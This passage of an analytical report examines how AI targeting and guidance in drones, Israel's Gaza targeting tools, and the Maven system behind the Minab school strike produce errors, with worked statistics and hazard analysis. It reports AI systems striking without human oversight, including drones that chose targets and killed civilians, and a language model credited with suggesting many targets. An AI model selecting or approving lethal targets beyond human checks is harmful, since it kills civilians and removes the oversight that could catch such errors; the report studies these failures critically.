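Drones can also strike decoys and wrecks by mistake. CSIS reports that recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but that it needs constant new data as the enemy's tricks improve. Terminal guidance alone doesn't offer this protection because it only follows what the pilot marked. If the pilot marks a burnt-out tank, better guidance makes the drone more likely to hit it.

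Parts can vary even when the surroundings do not. China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and Ukrainian firms sell guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone, so software can easily end up behind a camera its developers never tried. The effect can be calculated for a simple way of judging distance, which the Swedish company Scaleout Systems has used on a strike drone. If an object of true height $H$ makes an image of height $h$ in a camera with focal length $f$, its distance is

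$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

If a new batch of cameras had a focal length 10 per cent longer than the software assumes, every object would look 10 per cent larger, and the software would place it about 9 per cent too close. The software would place a decoy built at 80 per cent of full size 25 per cent too far away. Measuring one camera from each batch would catch the focal-length error but not the error caused by the decoy.

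Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. Manual piloting takes many hours of practice, so the shorter training is a great advantage for an army short of people. However, it leaves little time to learn how to recognize a failing target lock or which weather the software handles badly. The routine that Patriot crews had learned did not prepare them for false alarms in 2003.

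### What a drone does when the link fails

Designers program in advance what an uncrewed aircraft does after it loses contact with its operator. The usual choices are to return, land, loiter or continue, and each makes sense in some situations.

| Default | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Peacetime flights with good satellite navigation | The enemy jams navigation as well, or an armed drone comes back towards its own crew |
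| Land | An unarmed drone over an empty field | Civilians find a live explosive, or the enemy recovers the software |
| Loiter | A brief gap in the signal | The jamming lasts until the battery is empty |
| Continue | A pilot has just marked an enemy vehicle on an empty road | The pilot marked the wrong object, or somebody has since moved close to it |

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue to its target after the pilot loses the link. The risk grows with the time between the last human check and the impact. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to arrive. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres and could enter the target area. The pilot could see the car and turn the drone away only if the link still worked.

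A drone's navigation error grows as it flies farther without contact. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could stray enough to endanger friendly forces or civilians. If the error were 1 per cent of the distance, the drone would begin its search two kilometres from the intended place, perhaps over a village. The same percentage over a two-kilometre FPV flight is only 20 metres. The specialist therefore expected drones to still need operators, at least to bring them to the right area.

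Stopping can also be dangerous. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen American drone boats running software from Anduril, a U.S. arms maker, automatically went idle in a May 2025 exercise when they did not follow their instructions. Sailors warned of a possible threat to life, dev.ua reported.

### When software chooses the target

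From interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack and that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones generally still needed an operator to identify a target. An earlier exception has been reported but not confirmed. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), drones that Ukrainian forces tested near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight of the strikes.

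The Hornet is an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards a rough target area, where software finds Russian military targets and steers the drones to them, according to an analyst from the defence publisher Janes cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

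A Hornet that finds its own target counts as an autonomous weapon under the American directive, even though people chose the area it searches and supplied the training footage. Those choices limit what it can hit, but nobody checks the particular vehicle it selects. An FPV drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon under the directive.

In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, struck a wall and killed three civilians with its debris, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that operators had sent it to the general area and that software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found commercial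 Nvidia computers but no communication antennas in wreckage from this and other strikes. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable.

The investigators work for one side in the war, but it is hard to explain how a pilot could have steered a drone without an antenna. The missing antenna also meant that nobody could call off the attack when people came near. However, the deaths may not have resulted from a blind spot. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect civilians to be there, and the operators may have accepted that risk.

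### How often guided drones hit

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees put the success rate of manually piloted drones at around 10 to 20 per cent and that of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 per cent. They also said that one or two drones could now do what had previously taken eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, because at a hit rate of $p$ an attacker needs $1/p$ drones per hit on average, or 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones.

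The improvement is probably real, because jamming defeats a manual pilot so often. Its size is less certain, because the figures came from manufacturers and officers with an interest in the technology, and nobody appears to have published an independent trial comparing similar crews on similar targets with and without the software. CSIS also writes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", so a near miss may count as a success. When a drone attacks without a link, only another drone or an observer can confirm what it hit.

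Ukraine has since held a more uniform test. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology organisation, gave seven companies the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts.

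Three attempts reveal little about any one product. If a module's true hit rate is $p$ and its attempts are independent, it passes with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that misses half the time is as likely to pass the test as to fail it, but the result for the whole group is stronger evidence of accuracy. If all seven modules had a true hit rate of 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time, so most were probably better than that. RBC-Ukraine mentions no jamming, smoke or decoys in the test, and hit rates may be lower at the front.

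RBC-Ukraine also reports that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026. This figure reflects how widely soldiers use the guidance, but readers cannot calculate a hit rate from it without the number of launches. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) quotes a warning from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, that AI "can make mistakes". It also puts Ukraine's losses to jamming and other causes at roughly 10,000 drones a month.

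### Helsing's HX-2

Some of the well-funded drones that Western companies brought to the war performed badly at first. The German company Helsing designed its HX-2 to strike targets up to 100 kilometres away despite jamming. In front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, only 25 per cent of the drones launched successfully, according to a German defence ministry presentation described by the Kyiv Post. A Ukrainian document recorded five hits in 14 cases, according to the newspaper Welt, as reported in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The document listed the causes as unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

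UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that some AI functions were not installed on the drones Ukraine tested, and that jamming cut the drones' links to their operators. A faulty catapult caused the launch failures. A drone succeeds only if every step works, so the probabilities multiply. If 25 per cent of the drones launch and 36 per cent of those hit a target, only 9 per cent of all the drones hit one, though the real share may differ because the two figures come from separate documents. At that launch rate, even perfect terminal guidance could not raise the share above 25 per cent.

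Helsing disputes much of this. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), the company denied a high failure rate on take-off and said it was too early to judge the HX-2's performance at the front. It also told Militarnyi that the unit which tested the drone had requested over 1,000 more, and that trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya had produced hit rates close to 100 per cent.

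Fourteen cases are a small sample, compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent, but not with one near 100. A drone that hit nine times in ten would score five or fewer hits in about one in a million series of 14 strikes. If both sets of results are accurate, either the conditions or the drones must have differed greatly between the front and the test ranges.

Early results for Helsing's HX-2 drone may be out of date. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025 and valued the drone near Donetsk, where Russia jams the satellite-internet service Starlink. Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" against moving targets in a three-week European trial in Portugal, without usable satellite navigation. Defense Express analysts,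 cited in Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*, caution that the combat claims are hard to check independently.

The HX-2 has its own radio link and does not need Starlink. A working drone that depends on an outside network can be disabled by the network company's decisions as well as by jamming. Channel 24 reports that SpaceX, which runs Starlink, prevented its terminals from working when they move faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. President Volodymyr Zelensky said this effectively stopped Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working against Russian attack drones. The problem persisted into late October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

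### Anduril's drones and the need for updates

Early in the war, Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where they struggled under jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the loss of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using another Anduril drone, the Altius, in 2024 after its fighters found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, dev.ua reported.

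In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, an article by Chomsky, the company acknowledged that both drones struggled early on, but said that jamming had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. It has since kept engineers beside Ukrainian units almost continuously and redesigned the Ghost using their feedback. It also described finding and fixing a software fault in the Altius launcher within two days during a trial elsewhere. A video in DroneXL (2025), a summary of the Reuters investigation, shows the redesigned Ghost spinning out of control in January 2025, so the new version had its own faults. Anduril says that it identified the cause and that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the same exercise.

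Quick repair of this kind is now part of how drones work in Ukraine. According to CSIS, the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. It then retrains the model and updates every station remotely. The Avengers team lets approved manufacturers train their camera software on footage that matches their drone's altitude, resolution and camera type. It also keeps a separate set of test images, including tanks under nets and in bushes, to check hurried updates before release. Scaleout claims it can adapt a model trained in a desert for use in a city within a day, according to Channel 24's *Шведский стартап разработал малую ИИ-модель для автономного распознавания и атаки целей дронами*.

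A simple model shows what happens to a drone without such support. Suppose the enemy makes an important change, such as a new jammer or decoy, at random times but on average every $m$ weeks, and the answer reaches the front $d$ weeks later. The share of the time in which at least one change remains unanswered is

$$1 - e^{-d/m}$$

If changes come every eight weeks on average, a team that takes one week to respond is behind about 12 per cent of the time. A team that takes 12 weeks is behind about 78 per cent of the time, even though its drone still works as it did when delivered.

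Stored drones fall behind in the same way. The Kyiv Post reported that Helsing had delivered about half of an order for 4,000 HF-1 drones, an earlier model than the HX-2, and that some 40 per cent of those delivered, or about 800, were still in Ukraine's inventory in November 2025. Critics in Ukraine called the HF-1 expensive and ineffective, so age was not the only reason the drones stayed in the inventory. But someone would have to unpack each one and load the current software, and software corrections can be slow to reach equipment in the field, as happened with the Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991.

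### A strike inside a mapped area

In a test in Sweden in January 2026, a drone went beyond terminal guidance by choosing its own target and attacking it without needing a radio link. The low-cost drone was from BAE Systems Bofors and ran Scaleout's software. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that it detected several possible targets, worked out their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished in under 320 seconds.

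People had made many of the choices beforehand. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map they had drawn. They also set the limits of the mission, with an armoured engineering vehicle as the target, and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by to take over. Scaleout described a separate strike demonstration in snow at −18 °C. This is evidence that its system can work in winter, though one flight cannot show how often. Tom's Hardware found no NATO order and no combat use of the system.

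The ranking works only if the area contains something worth attacking. If the only vehicles inside the boundary are a tractor and a school bus, a program that simply attacks the highest-ranked object will attack one of them. A minimum score would let the drone return without attacking, unless the software mistakenly gave the tractor a high score. The map also needs an expiry time, because families may return to a village that was empty when somebody drew the boundary, and a drone programmed to look for armoured vehicles won't necessarily report them.

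## Targeting software and civilian life in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to find people or buildings to attack. Because the software only recommends targets, it is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon. Israeli military leaders say that their tools do not act autonomously, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. But a reviewer who has only seconds for each recommendation can do little but accept it. The assumptions in the software and its data then largely determine whom the military attacks, as they do in an autonomous weapon.

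### How the tools used in Gaza work

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four tools that the Israeli military has used in the war that began in October 2023.

| Tool | Reported function |
|---|---|
| Lavender | Scores residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group |
| The Gospel | Lists buildings and other structures to attack |
| Where's Daddy? | Alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often a family home |
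| Evacuation monitor | Uses phone signals to estimate how many people have left each of 620 blocks |

The researchers relied on public statements, press reports, interviews and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. They could not establish when and where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer by September.

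The best technical description of Lavender comes from a talk in February 2023 by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The tool uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. It receives records of people the military already suspects, along with unlabelled records of other residents, and looks for features that are more common among the suspects. It then gives each resident a score, and officers choose the threshold above which someone becomes a potential target.

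A standard version of the method rests on one equation. If $x$ stands for the features in a person's record, then

$$P(\text{already a suspect} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{member} \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the share of all members whom the military has already identified. Suppose that one in ten people with a certain pattern of calls is already a suspect, and that the military has identified a quarter of all members. The estimated chance that a person with this pattern is a member is then $0.1/0.25$, or 40 per cent. But the equation assumes that every kind of member is equally easy to identify. If the military has found half of the members who make such calls, because the calls are easy to intercept, the true chance is only 20 per cent. The military has not disclosed how Lavender handles this problem.

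The threshold matters as much as the scores. In this invented example, officers lower it in two steps to get more targets:

| Threshold | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share wrong overall | Share wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 80 | 22,000 | 2,100 | 10% | 15% |
| 70 | 42,000 | 12,100 | 29% | 50% |

An officer who has heard that the list is 90 per cent accurate may see little harm in lowering the threshold from 80 to 70, although half of the people this adds do not belong on the list.

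### The officers' account and the military's reply

Abraham (2024) gave the first detailed public account of Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. According to Common Dreams, he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to choose targets. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that all the quoted officials are anonymous.

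*'Lavender'* reports that, according to the officers, the military relied almost completely in the first weeks of the war on the Lavender program, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI Systems and Munitions in Gaza*, an online summary of the reporting, puts the error rate at about 10 per cent.

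If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were errors, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The 10 per cent must refer to people on the list, because a tenth of even one million residents would be 100,000, far more than the whole list. The figure also depends on what the military counted as an error. A clerk on a Hamas payroll might count as a correct result and still be a civilian under the laws of war.

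At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours. The 20-second check catches an error only when the marked person is a woman. Even if half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, which is unlikely, 1,850 men would still pass the check. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer, so it is unclear how typical it was.

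Sumability reports that the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. The military described Lavender as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". According to Sylvia (2025), it says that such tools help analysts manage intelligence and do not create targets autonomously. It has been more open about The Gospel, saying in a statement in Dawn that the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

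These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a score, and a tool that only advises can determine the outcome if nobody questions its advice. The main dispute is over how carefully officers checked the software's output, and outsiders can't resolve it because the military hasn't given them access to its systems.

### Where the data mislead

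A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. It lists features that could raise a person's score, such as social connections, membership in a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address.

War makes some of these features nearly useless. Human Rights Watch reports that the fighting has driven virtually all of Gaza's residents from their homes. Suppose that in peacetime 30 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians repeatedly change phones or addresses, so that such changes are 15 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. If war raises the shares to 95 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians, the changes hardly distinguish the two groups. A program that still gives these changes their peacetime weight will score many civilians above the threshold. The military campaign that the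 program supports has caused this distribution shift. Because most residents are civilians, even a small rise in the error rate adds many names to the list. The same effect contributed to the Patriot's false alarms about friendly aircraft in 2003.

A fighter may also sell his phone, lend it to a cousin or leave it with his parents. If the data link the phone number to a militant, whoever carries the phone is associated with his calls, contacts and movements. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person, especially in an emergency, when people may suddenly change numbers or devices.

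Rescue workers can resemble fighters in phone data. Both may call many colleagues at short notice and hurry towards an explosion while others leave. They may also share a chat group with officials of Hamas, which governed Gaza before the war. An analyst who listened to the calls would hear the difference, but a program that has only call records and locations could score the two alike, and checking that the person is male would not reveal the mistake.

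Tools that link people to buildings put families at risk even when Lavender has identified a fighter correctly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that The Gospel may look for places that recur in intelligence reports about a militant. In Gaza, the most likely place is his family's home. The number of reports measures how often he is there, not whether anyone uses the building for fighting.

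Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a marked person returns home, often to his family, according to The Conversation. In a war, the same home may also shelter several displaced families. One officer told +972 that the military bombed suspects at home as a first option because "It’s much easier to bomb a family’s home", in an extract from Transcend Media Service. The military accepts the risk of killing a suspect's relatives, but its blind spot is how many other people have moved in.

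Any delay between the alert and the strike adds another source of error. If one in ten of the marked men still at home leaves each hour, only about 53 per cent are there after six hours, while the rest of the household has probably stayed. Checking a man's phone again just before the strike helps only if he took it with him when he left.

### Counting people by their phones

The evacuation monitor estimated how many civilians remained in each part of Gaza. In October 2023 the military showed journalists a map of the 620 blocks, coloured by how many of their residents had left. The monitor reportedly tracked over one million phones, close to the 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war. Officers said the military used the map to help decide what it could do in an area and which weapons it could use.

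The system located phones partly by the masts they could reach. In a simple version of such an estimate, planners count the phones in an area and divide by the number of phones they expect per person:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{a}$$

Here $D$ is the number of phones detected and $a$ is the number per person in normal times. But the network detects a phone only if it has power and can reach a working mast. If a share $p$ of phones have power and a share $m$ of those can reach a mast, then $D = N a p m$, where $N$ is the true number of people. The estimate becomes

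$$\hat{N} = N p m$$

An example with one phone for every two people shows how large the error can be. The military has not published the formula it used.

| Situation in one apartment building | People inside | Phones detected | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal power and network | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Power cut, 30% of phones still charged | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| Half of the charged phones also lose their mast | 40 | 3 | 6 |
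| Another 40 people take shelter there | 80 | 6 | 12 |

In the third row, the estimate is six people even though nobody has left, because the power cut and the damaged network have taken most phones offline. With power and the network working, the same estimate would mean that 85 per cent of residents had left. The count can also miss everyone in a small house. If each phone has a 15 per cent chance of being detectable, a family with four phones shows no signal with probability $0.85^4$, or about 52 per cent. The true chance may be higher, because one damaged mast can disconnect all four phones at once.

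Early in the war in Gaza, Israel cut the power lines, the only power station stopped for lack of fuel, and the fighting did massive damage to the phone network. Human Rights Watch concluded that phone data could therefore mislead commanders into believing that few or no civilians were present. Bombing made the error worse, because destroying a phone mast also made the surrounding streets look emptier in the data.

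Planners who knew $pm$ could correct the estimate by dividing by it, but power and coverage vary from street to street and hour to hour. If planners assumed that 30 per cent of phones were detectable when the true share was 15 per cent, the corrected estimate would still leave out half the people.

The location of each phone was also uncertain. If an estimate is off by up to 100 metres in any direction, the phone could be anywhere within about 31,000 square metres, an area large enough for dozens of houses. When the nearest mast fails, a phone may connect to a more distant one, which makes the location even less precise.

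In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website that resembled the data described in press accounts of its phone-tracking population monitor. The population figures for the 620 blocks matched a census about ten years old. A population growing by 2.5 per cent a year increases by 28 per cent in ten years, so the starting count for a block could be too low even before any phones stopped working. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that the military used these figures in operations.

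Software also counted people in drone footage, two people told the newspaper whose report appeared in the NZ Herald. The footage helps outdoors, but a drone's camera can't see through a roof, so both the phone count and the drone count miss a family indoors with dead phones.

Undercounting the people in a building can lead a military to approve a strike that its own limit would forbid. The NZ Herald reports that the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said the military accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. In the last row of the table, the estimate of 12 would fall within that limit, but the building holds 80 people.

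### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, NDTV's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

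Analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In April, the inquiry's findings reached U.S. Central Command, which carried out the strike, according to Egypt Independent. By 8 October the Pentagon had still not publicly acknowledged responsibility, members of Congress wrote in a letter (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). In mid-October it still called the investigation ongoing, and advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

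The evidence that the target data were out of date is strong, because anyone can compare the officials' account with commercial satellite images. The school stood on land that a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had once occupied. This chronology combines the officials' account with image analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026):

| Date | Changes at the site | American records |
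|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | Separate entrances appear | Main database lists an IRGC facility |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible, and the dividing walls are complete | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls and a football pitch are visible | No change |
| 2019 | The site is openly a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate system |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic from other buildings | No change |
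| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Main database still lists an IRGC facility |

The analyst's note never reached commanders because the system that held it had no link to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 congressional auditors had already reported long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

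NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the chronology, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed a school and nobody recognised it. Newer images would prevent a repeat only if age was the problem. If the database lists a school as a naval base, an analyst may misidentify it even in a recent image.

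The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, some people knew that the data were old and took the risk. The number of other targets with the same alert is not public. If there were hundreds, the alerts would have done little to help reviewers decide which entries to check first.

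### What part the software played

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flawed intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

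If the officials are right, Maven passed on an error that people had made years earlier, and staff trusted it to do a check that Palantir says it was not meant to do. Officials could not explain why staff expected Maven to do the check. The staff's belief resembles the Gettysburg crew's false confidence in IFF.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Sources in Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, including former military officials, said that the compound probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and studied the images. The article appeared in March, before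 Bloomberg reported that investigators had found excessive reliance on AI, but the two accounts are compatible, since people created the false entry and others may have trusted Maven to catch it.

Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder credited it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

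Officials told Bloomberg that no specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The rules did not require such a review, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A United Nations fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission reports to the UN Human Rights Council, which the White House dismissed as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

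### The case for targeting software

Maven reportedly cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. That speed is valuable against a missile launcher that may move within the hour. The Minab school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States chose when to start the war, so speed was worth much less there.

Staff could also have spent the saved time checking the target list. For illustration, if a list has 1,000 fixed targets, 0.5 per cent of them become civilian each year, and nobody updates it for ten years, about 49 entries will be wrong. Spending half an hour checking each site would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts, which a large military headquarters could probably manage.

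Software might also find errors that tired staff miss. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

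This evidence supports using software to check targets, but it doesn't show that software makes fewer targeting errors than people do. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a comparison of the two on the same targets, or said how many anomalies the new function missed. Even if software halved the error rate, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by 50 per cent if the military attacked three times as many targets. Sylvia concludes that Israel has used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

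*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran after a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. An automatic check could relieve those people of some work if it draws on information that the target database lacks. Public maps and listings could provide that information for a school that has been open for years, but not for a family in Gaza that moved into a neighbour's flat the night before a strike.

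## Looking for blind spots at the design stage

Designers can look for some blind spots before they build anything. If the Patriot's designers had written down a limit on running time, for example, the crew at Dhahran would have had a reason to restart their computer.

### Writing down the operating envelope

A full description of a machine's operating envelope covers the people and supplies around it as well as the weather. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that manufacturers must tell customers which assumptions a safety analysis rested on, including those about the quality of maintenance. She also argues that users must report how the system performs.

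Part of the envelope for an invented resupply drone might look like this:

| Condition | Stated limit | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Up to 10 metres a second | The drone, from how far it drifts |
| Load | Up to 50 kilograms | The drone, from the power it needs to hover |
| Rotor blades | Up to 200 flying hours | A mechanic, before launch |
| Batteries | Never stored below freezing | The depot |
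| Operator | Trained on the current software, flying one drone | The unit's commander, before launch |
| Landing zone | Clear of people | The patrol waiting there |

A limit protects people only if someone checks it, and the drone itself can check only the first two. Small lapses also add up. If an envelope has 20 conditions, and each holds independently on 98 per cent of flights, all 20 hold on only $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent, of flights, so about one flight in three breaks at least one condition.

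Checks made during a flight also rest on assumptions. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second on a battery that lasts 1,000 seconds might be programmed to turn back at half charge. This works in still air, but with a tailwind of 5 metres a second, the drone covers 12.5 kilometres in the first 500 seconds. Flying home against the same wind at 15 metres a second, it covers only 7.5 kilometres before the battery runs out, and comes down 5 kilometres short. The software needs to account for the wind as well as the charge when deciding when to turn back.

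Machine learning makes such checks harder, because no gauge measures how far a scene differs from the training images. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest having the system notify its operator when it reaches the edge of its envelope, or building in a safety margin by designing it to work somewhat beyond the expected conditions. They concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that confirming an envelope is correct remains an open research problem.

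### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands, receives feedback, and keeps a picture of the thing it controls, called a process model. If the process model is wrong, the controller can give a dangerous command even when every part of the system works.

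Suppose the resupply drone takes off for a clearing where a patrol is waiting. During the flight, the patrol needs the clearing to treat wounded soldiers, so it moves the landing zone 600 metres east.

The analysis starts with losses, meaning anything the people involved find unacceptable:

- L-1: People die or suffer injuries.
- L-2: The patrol runs out of supplies.
- L-3: The enemy obtains the load.

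Analysts then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, the drone comes down where people are (H-1, leading to L-1), or the patrol can't collect the load (H-2, leading to L-2 and L-3). Leveson and Thomas advise against naming broken parts at this stage, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" may overlook other ways to reach the same state. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the drone must not come down where people are".

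The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback they get. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Picture of the landing zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Tells the operator where to deliver | Radio calls from the patrol | The patrol's latest report |
| Operator | Sends the route, can order a return | The drone's position and battery charge | The last position from headquarters |
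| Flight software | Steers the drone and releases the load | Satellite position and height | The last position it accepted |

The patrol is missing from the first column because it commands nothing. The operator who can stop the drone can't see the clearing, but the patrol can. The K-MAX team in Afghanistan had a similar gap between the pilots and the observers at the outpost. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose such a flaw.

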